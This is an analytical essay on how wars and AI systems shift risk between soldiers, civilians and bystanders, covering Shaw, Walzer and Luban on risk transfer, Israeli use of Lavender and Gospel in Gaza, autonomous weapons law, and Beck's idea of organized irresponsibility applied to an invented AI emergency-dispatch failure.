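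Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* is the best-known modern book on the ethics of war, thought it was too easy to excuse soldiers for killing civilians just because they did not intend the deaths. Soldiers could meet that condition without changing their plans. Walzer therefore requires that they also intend to reduce the foreseeable harm as far as possible, which they can show only through their actions. If saving civilians means risking soldiers' lives, he writes, "that risk must be accepted".

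Walzer's example is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War whose job was to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, even though armed Germans could have come out too. Walzer thinks Richards did what anyone should expect of a soldier.

The attack on a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia shows the difference Walzer's requirement makes. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft fired a guided bomb at the bridge. The person controlling the bomb saw movement there too late to divert it, and it hit a passenger train. Since the bridge was still standing, the controller aimed a second bomb at its far end, but the train had slid forward and was hit again. At least ten people died. The ICTY committee concluded that nobody had targeted the train deliberately, so the doctrine of double effect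 can excuse the first bomb fairly easily. The second is harder to justify under Walzer's requirement, because the crew would have to explain why destroying the bridge could not wait once they knew there were passengers on it.

Walzer also argued that because war necessarily endangers civilians, soldiers owe them only "due care", though he found it hard to say how much care that is. Shaw answers that such a vague standard might be adequate when both sides' soldiers are dying in large numbers, but not for the first months in Afghanistan, when the enemy killed one American while American bombs killed over a thousand civilians. He argues that in practice Western forces reduce the risk to civilians only as far as they must to avoid bad publicity. If so, they will take more care where a camera crew might reach than where nobody will film. Shaw's evidence is mostly indirect, drawn from the lopsided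 death tolls and remarks such as Cook's. It shows that publicity matters to governments, but not that publicity alone determines how careful they are.

### How much risk soldiers must take

One defence of putting soldiers' safety first is that a state has a duty to the people it sends to fight. In a 2005 article, the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and Major General Amos Yadlin described a soldier as "a citizen in uniform", who in Israel is often a conscript. They argued that a state should put its own civilians' safety above its soldiers', but its soldiers' safety above that of civilians who are neither its citizens nor under its control.

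The defenders can also point to more accurate weapons. Bombers in the Second World War could at best hit within one to five miles of a target, depending on the period. NATO released 23,614 bombs and missiles over Yugoslavia and killed about 500 civilians, or one for every 47 munitions. The committee at the ICTY found nothing inherently unlawful about flying above the reach of air defences. For part of the campaign, a minimum altitude of 15,000 feet may have prevented pilots from checking targets by eye, but the committee thought that modern technology let them distinguish military from civilian targets in the vast majority of cases. Shaw himself accepts that "indiscriminate" is the wrong word for this kind of bombing. But a weapon can be safer for civilians than its predecessor and still keep most of the danger away from its user, so these points don't settle how soldiers and civilians should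 divide the remaining risk.

Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit replied to Kasher and Yadlin in 2009 with four imagined cases. In each, Hezbollah has captured an Israeli kibbutz and the Israeli army must retake it. The hostages are first Israelis, then American Jews who support Israel, then Americans who came to protest against it, and finally Lebanese villagers Hezbollah has brought in as human shields. Each change seems too small to alter how much risk the soldiers must take, so the soldiers owe the Lebanese villagers the same care as the Israelis.

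Luban reaches the same conclusion by separating two duties. An army has a special duty to protect its own people from the enemy, but anyone who causes violence has a general duty to protect innocent people from it. A motorist abroad, for example, must drive as carefully as at home, even though the pedestrians are foreigners. The philosopher Seth Lazar has objected that if this general duty always outweighed special ones, no state could defend its citizens by war, since every war harms innocent people. Luban replies that an army choosing between close fighting and distant bombardment can still defend its citizens by fighting at close range. This reply works only where close fighting is feasible, as Luban assumes it is in his main example.

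Luban proposes comparing tactics by their *risk transfer ratio*, the extra risk that the distant tactic puts on civilians divided by the risk it spares soldiers. He applies it to Richards's case with invented numbers. Shouting a warning gives Richards a 50 percent chance of injury if Germans are in the cellar, and throwing the grenade without a warning is certain to hurt civilians if they are there, so the ratio is 2 to 1. If only one occupied cellar in ten hides Germans, the risk from shouting falls to 5 percent, and Luban puts the ratio at 20 to 1.

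He lowers Richards's risk to reflect how rarely Germans are in the cellars, but he does not adjust the civilians' risk similarly. This makes little difference when most cellars hold civilians. If nine in ten held Germans instead, always shouting would give Richards a 45 percent chance of injury per cellar and would save civilians in only one cellar out of ten. Richards would then take on more risk per cellar than he removed from civilians.

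Luban thinks that equal respect for lives rules out any ratio above one, and that a soldier's honour may require a lower ratio. He also limits the absolute risk soldiers must take; a 50 percent chance of injury, he thinks, is too much to ask. Four US Army officers who taught ethics at West Point told him that soldiers must accept some additional danger to spare civilians, though Luban admits that his sample is small and unrepresentative. The law is less definite. The treaty rules require "all feasible precautions" but don't specify how dangerous a precaution can be before it stops being feasible. Luban reads the proportionality rule as capping the ratio at one to one, but the ICTY committee's list of unresolved questions included how far commanders must expose their own forces to danger.

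A government could make a serious case that low casualties among its soldiers are a military necessity, because a country that loses its will to fight loses the war. Luban objects that this would let an army kill more foreign civilians the less its own public was willing to bear casualties, and would reward the public for being timid. Shaw thinks this same incentive drives Western governments.

### How the transfer changes

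In *Whose Life Is Worth More?*, the Israeli political scientist Yagil Levy argues that Shaw explains why governments transfer risk, but not why they transfer more of it at some times than at others. Levy proposes the idea of a *death hierarchy*, the order in which a state in effect values the lives of its soldiers, its own civilians and enemy noncombatants. When one group moves up the order, another bears more of the risk.

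In Levy's account, how much risk a state puts on each group depends on two kinds of legitimacy: how far the public accepts the deaths of soldiers, and how far people at home and abroad accept the use of force. When the public strongly supports military sacrifice, states send soldiers from the educated middle class, as Israel did in the West Bank in 2002. When support is moderate, they rely more on soldiers from poorer families and minorities, as Britain did in Basra in 2006–07. If the public accepts neither soldiers' deaths nor heavy force, the army holds back and the state's own civilians may be less safe, as when Israel was reluctant to act in Gaza in 2008. If the public rejects soldiers' deaths but accepts heavy force, the risk moves to enemy civilians, as in Kosovo.

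These conditions can change within months. In April 2004, US-led forces attacked the Iraqi city of Fallujah and stopped after three weeks, mainly because of criticism over civilian deaths. They returned in November with a slower plan and strict rules against firing at noncombatants except in self-defence. The second attack killed more civilians than the first. The criticism had influenced the plan, as Shaw would expect, but commanders loosened the rules as the fighting went on.

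Written rules are therefore poor evidence of who bears the risk, and Levy thinks a single ratio of deaths is not much better. In an article on the political science site Good Authority, he compares two Israeli ground operations in Gaza, Cast Lead in 2008–09 and Protective Edge in 2014. He uses the Israeli military's counts of Palestinian deaths, which are lower than the United Nations'.

| | Cast Lead | Protective Edge |
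|---|---|---|
| Israeli soldiers killed in ground operations | 9 | 44 |
| Palestinian civilians killed | 295 | 761 |
| Palestinian combatants killed | 709 | 936 |
| Civilians killed per Israeli soldier | 33 | 17 |
| Combatants killed per Israeli soldier | 79 | 21 |
| Civilians killed per combatant | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Levy concludes that Israel's army shifted more risk to civilians in 2014 and would have lost more soldiers if it had not. The number of civilians killed for each combatant killed doubled. Civilian deaths per soldier killed fell by half, but the mission had changed. Soldiers went into crowded districts to destroy tunnels and were bound to lose more men fighting Hamas at close range.

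Fighting in crowded districts may kill more civilians whatever the tactics, which could explain the doubling, so Levy also looks for changes in what soldiers did. Troops used explosives with wide effects in populated areas, and one soldier testified that the rules allowed them to shoot anyone they saw within about 200 metres in neighbourhoods the army had told civilians to leave. Israel denies transferring risk and maintains that it respects proportionality. In *Israel transfers risk from its soldiers to Gaza civilians*, Shaw (2015) welcomed the study as an application of his own theory, so Levy's correction is better read as refining that theory than as competing with it.

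The same dispute returned in the war that began in 2023. Levy calculates that 68 civilians in Gaza had died for every Israeli soldier by October 2024, a higher ratio than in Gaza in 2014 or Fallujah in 2004. In the BESA Center's *Levy's Anti-IDF Argument Shows a Loss of Moral Direction*, Ortal (2024) objects that Levy relies on numbers with little evidence from the field, and argues that by the same numbers, the army distinguished unusually well between fighters and civilians. Hamas reported about 43,000 dead, and Israel said about 17,000 of them were fighters, which implies about 1.5 civilians per combatant, nearly twice the ratio for 2014. The comparison is loose because Levy's earlier figures came from Israel alone, but it does not help Ortal's case. Ortal is right, however, that ratios cannot settle the matter without evidence of how the army fought, which Levy's own method also requires.

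### From war to civilian technology

Shaw's theory is relevant to technology not built as a weapon, as well as to the AI that some armies now use to help choose targets. Blum and Luban (2014) point out in *Unsatisfying Wars* that the morality of risk transfer is not only a military subject. They argue that a state may not keep fighting until its own risk is close to zero if this endangers outsiders, because every country has to live with some risk. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi company should not remove the last small danger to its passengers by creating a much larger one for pedestrians.

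The company has a commercial reason to protect its customers inside the car, much as a government has a political reason to protect its soldiers. If Shaw is right about publicity, companies would probably respond faster to one filmed crash than to a rise in injuries that appears only in statistics.

AI deployment, like war, also causes predictable "accidents". A company whose self-driving cars make millions of trips can estimate how many pedestrians they will injure next year, though not which ones. Each crash may be an accident in the ordinary sense, but the number of crashes depends partly on how the company has set its cars to brake and swerve. Companies, like armies, can most easily deny responsibility for the harms that are hardest to count, such as illness from a data centre's exhaust. Ulrich Beck made this difficulty central to his theory of industrial risk.

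But a company, unlike an army, has no enemy. The law of war lets soldiers kill enemy combatants and accepts some civilian deaths in return for a military advantage. Kaempf argues that soldiers may kill each other because each is in danger from the other, and he doubts that this permission survives when one side faces almost no danger. Pedestrians never threatened the robotaxi company, and they have nothing like combatant status that could make it lawful to kill them. Harm that might be proportionate in a battle may therefore be inexcusable on a street, and wartime standards of care are too low for a company.

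Walzer's demand that soldiers accept risk to protect civilians does not apply directly to robotaxi passengers, because soldiers accept danger as part of their work and passengers have only paid for a ride. Luban notes that people rarely blame someone for buying a large SUV, even though it protects its owner at the expense of people in smaller cars. He thinks a firm that uses explosives is different, because it created the hazard and must not flee an accident and leave bystanders in danger. A robotaxi company has something in common with both, but it decides how a whole fleet behaves and earns money from every trip, which brings it closer to the explosives firm. It can also often make pedestrians safer by spending money or slowing its cars, without asking passengers to accept more danger. A commander has fewer such options, so the company has less excuse for shifting risk onto pedestrians.

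Levy's measure needs little change to apply to robotaxis. In the earlier example, the new design raised the number of pedestrians hurt per injured occupant from 1 to 7. The same rise could occur without a new design if the company moved its cars from quiet suburbs to a crowded city centre. To tell which change caused the rise, an investigator would need injury counts for each group, records of where the cars had driven and a dated list of software changes. Much of this information is available only to the company.

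## Does military AI move danger from soldiers to civilians?

Armies use AI in several ways, and only some of them put civilians in more danger. Software can recommend targets to officers, who decide whether to attack. An *autonomous weapon system* (AWS) selects and strikes a target without further human decision. Uncrewed vehicles do dangerous jobs in place of soldiers, often by remote control and with little AI. All of these can protect soldiers. Whether they also transfer risk to civilians, in Shaw's sense, depends on how the army would otherwise have fought.

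### Robots in place of soldiers

Ukrainian units send small ground robots to carry food and ammunition to front-line positions and to bring wounded soldiers back. Drones attack almost anything that moves near the front, so a driver or stretcher team could easily die on the way. If a drone hits a supply robot, the unit loses a machine. Using the robot protects soldiers without putting nearby civilians in more danger than a trip by soldiers would. Supply robots may still endanger civilians indirectly, because a well-supplied unit can hold a village longer, which exposes any civilians still living there to more weeks of shelling.

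Armed robots are harder to judge, but they could make civilians safer. Frank Richards risked his own life to warn people in a cellar. An operator today could instead send in a robot with a loudspeaker and wait for an answer, since no soldier's life would depend on shooting first. But an army could also use the same robot to attack more cellars with less thought, so its effect on civilians depends heavily on the operator's orders.

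### Weapons that choose their own targets

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists several autonomous weapons, including Ukraine's Saker Scout drone and Israel's Harpy, which circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say armies have used drones that strike independently, but only in select cases.

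The pilot of an ordinary attack drone needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam or trace. A drone that completes the attack by itself lets the pilot stay further away. The danger to civilians depends much on where the drone is used. On an empty stretch of front, a drone that recognises tanks may endanger fewer people than the artillery it replaces. In a town, it also has to recognise people it must not attack. The legal scholar Marta Bo (2025) notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that many states admit it is difficult to train a system to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer fighting.

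More precise weapons can also encourage armies to use force. Human Rights Watch reports that AI target recognition and guidance have lowered the barriers to using lethal force in Ukraine. If attacks become easier, an army may attack more often, and the total danger to civilians can rise even though each attack is more precise. Nobody can say how large this effect is, because casualty counts rarely record whether a person or a program chose the target.

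### Lavender and Gospel

The most detailed evidence about software that recommends targets comes from the war in Gaza, where the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used two systems. Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) directs analysts to buildings and other objects, and Lavender holds information about people.

In November 2023, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* described Gospel from interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. One former officer said that a person looks at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the IDF, had said that the army once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day in 2021. Target files also recorded how many civilians an attack on a home would probably kill. Under an order called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike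 every target on file where the attack would kill five civilians or fewer.

Six intelligence officers who had served in the war said that the AI system Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants (Abraham, 2024). One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The army usually attacked these men at home at night, with their families present, because they were easier to find there. One officer told the *Guardian* of having permission to kill 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranked target (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

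If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The reports do not establish how many of them the army attacked.

The Israeli military (IDF) denies most of this. It told the *Guardian* that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and rejected any claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. In a fuller account, the IDF (2024, updated October 2026) says that an analyst must independently examine anything the tools suggest and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. It says a commander then assesses the expected civilian harm from that attack before deciding whether to strike. The IDF also maintains that the tools make errors less likely.

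The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did. A 20-second check could still be the independent examination those procedures require. The IDF gives no typical review time or error rate that would settle the matter. Its assurance that the tools cannot generate targets on their own is hard to reconcile with Kochavi's remarks and with its spokesperson's 2023 statement that Gospel allowed "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". But the journalists' sources are few and anonymous, and 20 seconds may have been one officer's habit rather than the norm.

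### Software and policy

Even if everything the officers said is true, AI may not have caused the deaths. +972 Magazine compiled the figures below on how many targets Israel struck in five campaigns in Gaza. The daily rates are calculated from those figures.

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast Lead, 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| Pillar of Defense, 2012 | 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
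| Protective Edge, 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| Guardian of the Walls, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| War from October 2023 | 15,000 | First 35 | 429 |

Israel first used Gospel in combat in 2021, yet it struck targets that year at about the same rate as before. +972 Magazine's sources said the air force still ran out of worthwhile targets after ten days. The rate tripled only in 2023, when the army had also loosened its rules. Previously, officers could mark a home for an attack likely to kill five civilians only if a senior Hamas commander lived there, but in 2023 they could also mark the homes of junior members. The air force also stopped firing small warning shots at roofs "where there is an enemy". About half the targets in the first five days were high-rises and public buildings, which the sources said the army bombed to put pressure on civilians.

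This suggests that policy mattered a great deal, though the comparison is rough because the 2021 campaign was short and involved no ground invasion, and the software had two more years to improve before the next campaign.

Each cause also increases the other's effect. An army can bomb many junior fighters' homes only if its analysts can find the homes and its rules permit the strikes. Suppose an army bombs 1,000 homes. Each strike kills the targeted man and five civilians, and one targeted man in ten is a civilian misidentified as a fighter, so 5,100 civilians die. Perfect identification would prevent 100 of the strikes and leave 4,500 civilian deaths. In this example, a stricter limit on civilian deaths per strike would save far more lives. If the army kept its imperfect software but struck only when at most one other person would die, it would kill no more than 1,100 civilians.

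It is also unclear how much the software protected soldiers. Intelligence analysts work far from the fighting, and Israeli aircrews faced little danger over Gaza. Bombing could have spared ground troops by killing fighters they would otherwise have met, but nobody has measured this. Lavender more clearly saved labour. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one analyst, whereas an hour on each would take about 18 years. Cost was also a factor, since the officer who spoke to the *Guardian* said the army did not want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people. When an army saves labour or money by skipping checks or using cheaper bombs, it can shift risk onto civilians even if no soldier is safer.

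### Accuracy and volume

Software could also protect civilians by telling them apart from fighters more reliably. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, sets out the argument that a system can sift far more intelligence than a tired analyst, so if more intelligence leads to greater accuracy, fewer civilians should die by mistake. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller made a similar case for autonomous weapons in a 2023 article, arguing that they would not share soldiers' negative emotions and cognitive biases.

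An AI system that is accurate on one set of data may not be accurate on a new battlefield. Bo adds that these systems depend on human assumptions about how fighters behave. Regularly changing phone numbers, for example, can count towards classifying someone as a combatant, but people who have fled their homes may change phones too.

Software that makes targeting more accurate can still lead to more mistaken attacks if the army attacks more often. Suppose analysts working by hand choose 100 targets a day and get 20 wrong. New software halves their error rate but lets them choose 400 targets a day, so they get 40 wrong, twice as many as before. A defender of the software could answer that the analysts used to make one mistake for every four fighters they found, and now make one for every nine. That is a good answer if the army would eventually have attacked all those fighters anyway. It fails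 if the extra targets are junior men whom the army would otherwise have left alone, as the Israeli officers described.

Speed was central to the US-led air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, US forces reportedly used Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, together with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Senior officials credited AI-enabled targeting with much of the campaign's pace and scale, while some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian casualties. Both claims are plausible, but neither is supported by a comparison with a slower campaign. In 2025, British forces tested a system called Asgard at a NATO exercise in Estonia, and its promoters said it could reduce the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours or days to minutes.

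### The duty to verify

An army cannot lawfully attack people just because software has marked them as targets. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. Israel and the United States have not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers these duties customary law, which also binds states that have not joined a treaty.

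"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Soldiers under fire may have only seconds to identify who is shooting at them. An officer who finds a rocket crew about to launch may also have little time, and waiting could get people on the officer's own side killed. Human Rights Watch accepts that circumstances matter but argues that an army cannot create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. If officers have 20 seconds per target because software has generated thousands of targets, they could check fewer targets more carefully.

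This argument is strongest for attacks on homes. If most of the homes were not being used for military activity, as +972 Magazine's sources said, a longer check would seldom have put anyone in immediate danger. The army could reply that a fighter at home tonight may be in a tunnel tomorrow. That is a stronger reason to act quickly against an important commander than against a junior member whom officers did not think worth an expensive bomb.

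### Who answers for a mistake

Courts generally convict people of unlawful attacks on civilians only if they acted with intent or knowledge. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians in a way nobody intended or foresaw, courts may have nobody to convict, a problem lawyers call the *accountability gap*.

Heller replies that the gap already exists. A soldier commits no war crime if he honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank or if his normally reliable missile malfunctions. In Heller's view, autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen the gap, and he expects them to make fewer mistakes than people.

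Bo agrees that a gap exists but doesn't accept that it is inevitable. She also thinks Heller is wrong to compare people with machines, because armies mostly combine the two. A mistake may begin with the person who labelled the training data, pass through the software and end with an officer who had no time to question it. There are also no reliable statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets, so it is hard to show that machines do better. When something goes wrong, the wrong person may be blamed. After some aviation accidents, investigators blamed the pilots even though automated systems had taken over much of the control.

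Part of the disagreement is about how to measure the gap. Suppose soldiers kill 100 civilians by mistake, and courts can hold someone responsible for 10 of the deaths. Machines then reduce the deaths to 50, but courts can hold nobody responsible for them. The number of deaths for which nobody can be held responsible has fallen from 90 to 50, which supports Heller, since the lives saved matter more than the lost prosecutions. But courts no longer give anyone a reason to reduce the remaining 50, which supports Bo.

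Bo expects the law to focus more on knowingly taking risks and on failures of supervision, and less on direct intent. That would matter in a case like Lavender. An officer who approves a target from a system known to be wrong one time in ten may not intend to kill a civilian, but can hardly call the risk unforeseeable. When Bo wrote in 2025, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting.

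### What civilians can claim

The laws of war protect civilians mainly by imposing duties on attackers. Civilians have no right to be heard before an attack and cannot refuse the risk, though they may receive a warning. The IDF reported that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza it made more than 25,000 live phone calls and sent millions of recorded calls, text messages and leaflets. But a warning helps only people who have somewhere safe to go. +972 Magazine describes a strike without warning on a residential building in the area Israel had told people to flee to.

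Redress is also hard to get. To show that an army failed to verify a target, a victim's family would need to know what the software recommended and how long someone spent checking it, but armies keep such records secret. Human Rights Watch wants states to disclose how they use AI in attacks and to create accessible ways for victims to obtain a remedy. It wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until such safeguards exist.

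New rules on autonomous weapons are at least two years away. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on such weapons by 2028. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that a clear majority of states had backed negotiating a binding protocol, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". By 3:30 in the morning, delegates had weakened the text by replacing that word and removing a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, but the ICRC (2026) also regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might fall short.

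The convention works by consensus, so any country, including those that develop these weapons, can block the final text. Even a strong agreement might not cover systems like Lavender and Gospel, because the Geneva talks concern weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention. In Gaza, a person approved each strike, however briefly. States discussed the wider military use of AI at separate UN meetings in June 2026, but only informally.

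## Why does nobody answer for risks that many hands produce?

The officer who approves a target in 20 seconds did not build the software, measure its error rate or write the rules for using it. Civilian technology divides work in the same way, and the people it injures often cannot find anyone who has to answer for the harm. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck tried to explain why in his 1986 book *Risk Society*.

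Beck calls a society a *risk society* when its main dangers come from its own technology and institutions. In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, Beck (1986) contrasts these dangers with older ones. Medieval streets stank because cities lacked sanitation, whereas modern toxins come from the scale of industrial production. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, Beck later argues that the new threats result from the successes of modernisation rather than its errors. For example, a pesticide can kill insects and improve harvests exactly as intended and still end up in mothers' milk.

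When pesticide ends up in milk, the pesticide's makers can call it an unforeseen side effect because nobody wanted it there. Beck thought this worked as a kind of licence. His *World at Risk* describes a "radical asymmetry" between those who take, define and profit from risks and those who suffer the consequences but had no part in the decision.

### Organized irresponsibility

When many people contribute to a risk, Beck writes, "everyone is cause and effect, and thus non-cause". Suppose fertiliser is poisoning the soil. Farmers spread it, but in Beck's account European farm policy forced them to overproduce to survive. Chemical companies sell only what the authorities license, the authorities rely on scientists, and the scientists do not farm the land.

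Ulrich Beck used the term *organized irresponsibility* for situations in which many actors jointly produce a risk and none can be held to account for it. Each actor may carry out its duties well, but those duties cover only part of the problem. Beck borrowed part of the explanation from Niklas Luhmann, who held that each part of modern society handles danger only in its own terms. Business considers prices, politics majorities, law guilt and science truth. Luhmann concluded that society could not really deal with environmental dangers. Beck agreed that existing institutions could not, and took this as a reason to change them.

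Galantino (2022), in *Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era*, traces the phrase "organised irresponsibility" to the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who used it before Beck, in 1951, to describe impersonal power. Before capitalism, Mills wrote, people could see who was powerful and knew whom to revolt against. In a large modern organisation they may never find out who decided. Mills asked who holds power and Beck asked who caused the damage, but in both cases the injured person has nobody to confront.

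### How four careful parties miss a stroke

Although Beck did not write about AI, Følstad and Brandtzaeg argue in *Risk Society and AI* that his theory fits it, partly because so many companies build their products on models from other companies. The following invented case shows how responsibility can get lost along such a chain.

A developer sells a general-purpose speech-to-text model. It gets 97 percent of words right in tests, and the developer tells customers to run their own tests before any medical use. A second firm adapts the model to rank emergency calls by urgency. It trains and tests the ranking software on old calls that human dispatchers had typed up, and the software recognises 96 percent of strokes.

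A city ambulance service buys the product after a one-month trial in which its dispatchers catch nine out of ten strokes that the software misses. The dispatcher on duty has 30 seconds to read the transcript of each low-ranked call. She raises the call's priority if she sees a warning sign on her list.

One night a man has a stroke, which slurs his speech. He says "I can't feel my arm", and the model transcribes it as "I can't find my alarm". The software gives the call a low priority and the dispatcher sees no warning sign. The ambulance takes an hour, and the man never regains the use of his arm.

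Slurred speech can cause both the software and the dispatchers to miss the same stroke. If the software misses 4 percent of strokes and dispatchers miss 10 percent, the service overlooks only 0.4 percent, provided the two checks fail independently. But suppose the model garbles the key words in half of all slurred calls, the software ranks 80 percent of the garbled calls low, and dispatchers reading the same garbled text miss 90 percent of those. The service then overlooks about 36 percent of callers with slurred speech.

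Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw a similar lesson from decades of research on industrial disasters. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the danger lies in how the components interact. They also warn that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities and ignore the result.

| Party | What it did | What it could have done | Evidence it holds |
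|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Published an error rate and a warning | Tested the model on slurred speech | Test results and training data |
| Adapting firm | Tested the ranking software on old calls | Used the model's own transcripts | The ranking software and its training calls |
| Ambulance service | Ran a trial and kept a human check | Let dispatchers hear the recordings | Recordings, transcripts and dispatch times |
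| Dispatcher | Applied the list of warning signs | Called the man back | Her memory of the call |

The man did not choose this system, but to get compensation he may have to prove which of the four caused his injury. Each can truthfully reply that the ambulance would have come sooner if one of the others had done more. They can also argue that a faster ambulance might not have saved his arm. Courts can divide liability among several defendants, but he first has to show what went wrong.

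Nobody had the job of testing the whole chain, from a real caller's voice to the arrival of the ambulance. Giving one named party that job would help more than asking each party to be more careful with its own part. More care might not have helped, since a model that is 98 percent accurate could still fail on slurred speech.

### Blame and the nearest person

The dispatcher is the easiest of the four to blame, because she was the last person to see the call. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology and its makers, even if she had little control over what happened.

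One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. The pilots made mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming the crash on pilot error alone leaves out how automation had made those mistakes likely.

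Blaming the nearest person for an accident is much older than AI. In a conversation published in *Revisiting Risk Society* (Culver, Egner and colleagues, 2011), Beck recalled eighteenth- and nineteenth-century arguments that a factory worker who hurt his arm must have made a mistake. In his 1986 chapter, he described managers of chemical plants in poor countries who issued strict safety rules, knew nobody could enforce them, and blamed accidents on the local people's carelessness. A rule that a human must review every AI decision can shift blame onto the reviewer in the same way if the reviewer has 30 seconds and cannot hear the call.

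Sometimes the blame falls on experts instead. Galantino describes how, after the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, a court convicted seven members of an official risk commission of manslaughter for assessing the danger poorly. The supreme court acquitted six of them in 2015, and the seventh received a two-year sentence. Local administrators had failed to have weak buildings checked and improved, but neither the courts nor the public held them to account. So organized irresponsibility can end with someone punished, though not necessarily the person who could have prevented the harm.

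Some operators deserve blame, such as a dispatcher who watches a film instead of reading the transcripts. But a fair judgment depends on what the operator could have known and changed, which is very little when a dispatcher has only a garbled transcript and half a minute.

### Who sets the tests and holds the evidence

Beck used the term *relations of definition* for the rules and powers that determine what counts as a risk, who must prove it and who must pay. He modelled it on Karl Marx's "relations of production", in which factory owners have power over workers because they own the machines. Beck thought that whoever defines a risk likewise has power over the people exposed to it.

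In the stroke case, the developer chose to report average accuracy, which doesn't show how accurate the system is on slurred speech. Beck made the same complaint about a 1985 report in which German government advisers called the population's exposure to lead harmless "on average". He noted that if one man eats two apples and another eats none, they have eaten one each on average.

The choice of what to measure can hide harm even from people looking for it. Kroll and colleagues describe software that selected high-risk patients for extra care, using past healthcare costs to estimate how ill each patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the software underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but missed it because they had chosen this measure.

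Companies also influence which tests a regulator accepts. When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner, it told regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker plane was sufficient evidence of safety. The subsystem worked differently in the airliner in important ways, and nobody told the pilots about the differences. After a series of fatal accidents, the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. Følstad and Brandtzaeg note that the European Union's AI Act also has companies assess the risk level of their own systems.

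A single missed call looks like bad luck, so to show that slurred speech caused the failure, the injured man would need to compare hundreds of stroke calls with their transcripts. The ambulance service has the recordings, the adapting firm has the ranking software, and he has only his medical records. The service also defines what counts as a failure, and Beck observed that the number of recognised victims rises or falls with the level of harm that officials call acceptable. If the service counts only delays of more than 90 minutes, its statistics will not include this man.

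A court could instead require the companies to prove that slurred speech made no difference. That would help him, but it would also expose them to claims they could not disprove, because some stroke patients lose the use of an arm however quickly the ambulance arrives. Requiring the companies to keep the records and hand them over would be a milder change, and would remove much of the companies' advantage.

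### Whom experts hold responsible

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is most vulnerable to 24 kinds of AI risk and who is most responsible for addressing them. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

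The experts rated the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of actor on scales from 1 to 5. They gave AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public and employees subject to AI decisions, median vulnerability ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks. Affected stakeholders scored only 2 to 3 for responsibility on most risks. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 to 5 for responsibility on nearly all risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did so on most. The experts rated users' responsibility as moderate at most, so they would probably not have put most of the blame on the dispatcher.

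Følstad and Brandtzaeg write that AI lacks clearly marked responsible actors, but these experts named some with little difficulty. Both can be true, because deciding who should prevent a type of harm is easier than proving who caused a particular injury.

Often one group faces a danger and another is responsible for preventing it. Airline passengers, for example, cannot inspect the engines. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation and other dangerous industries deal with this through mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, which are new or missing for AI. They warn of an "accountability sink", in which no one ends up responsible because many share the responsibility. Competition makes this worse, since a developer that slows down for safety loses ground to its rivals and may press governments for weaker rules.

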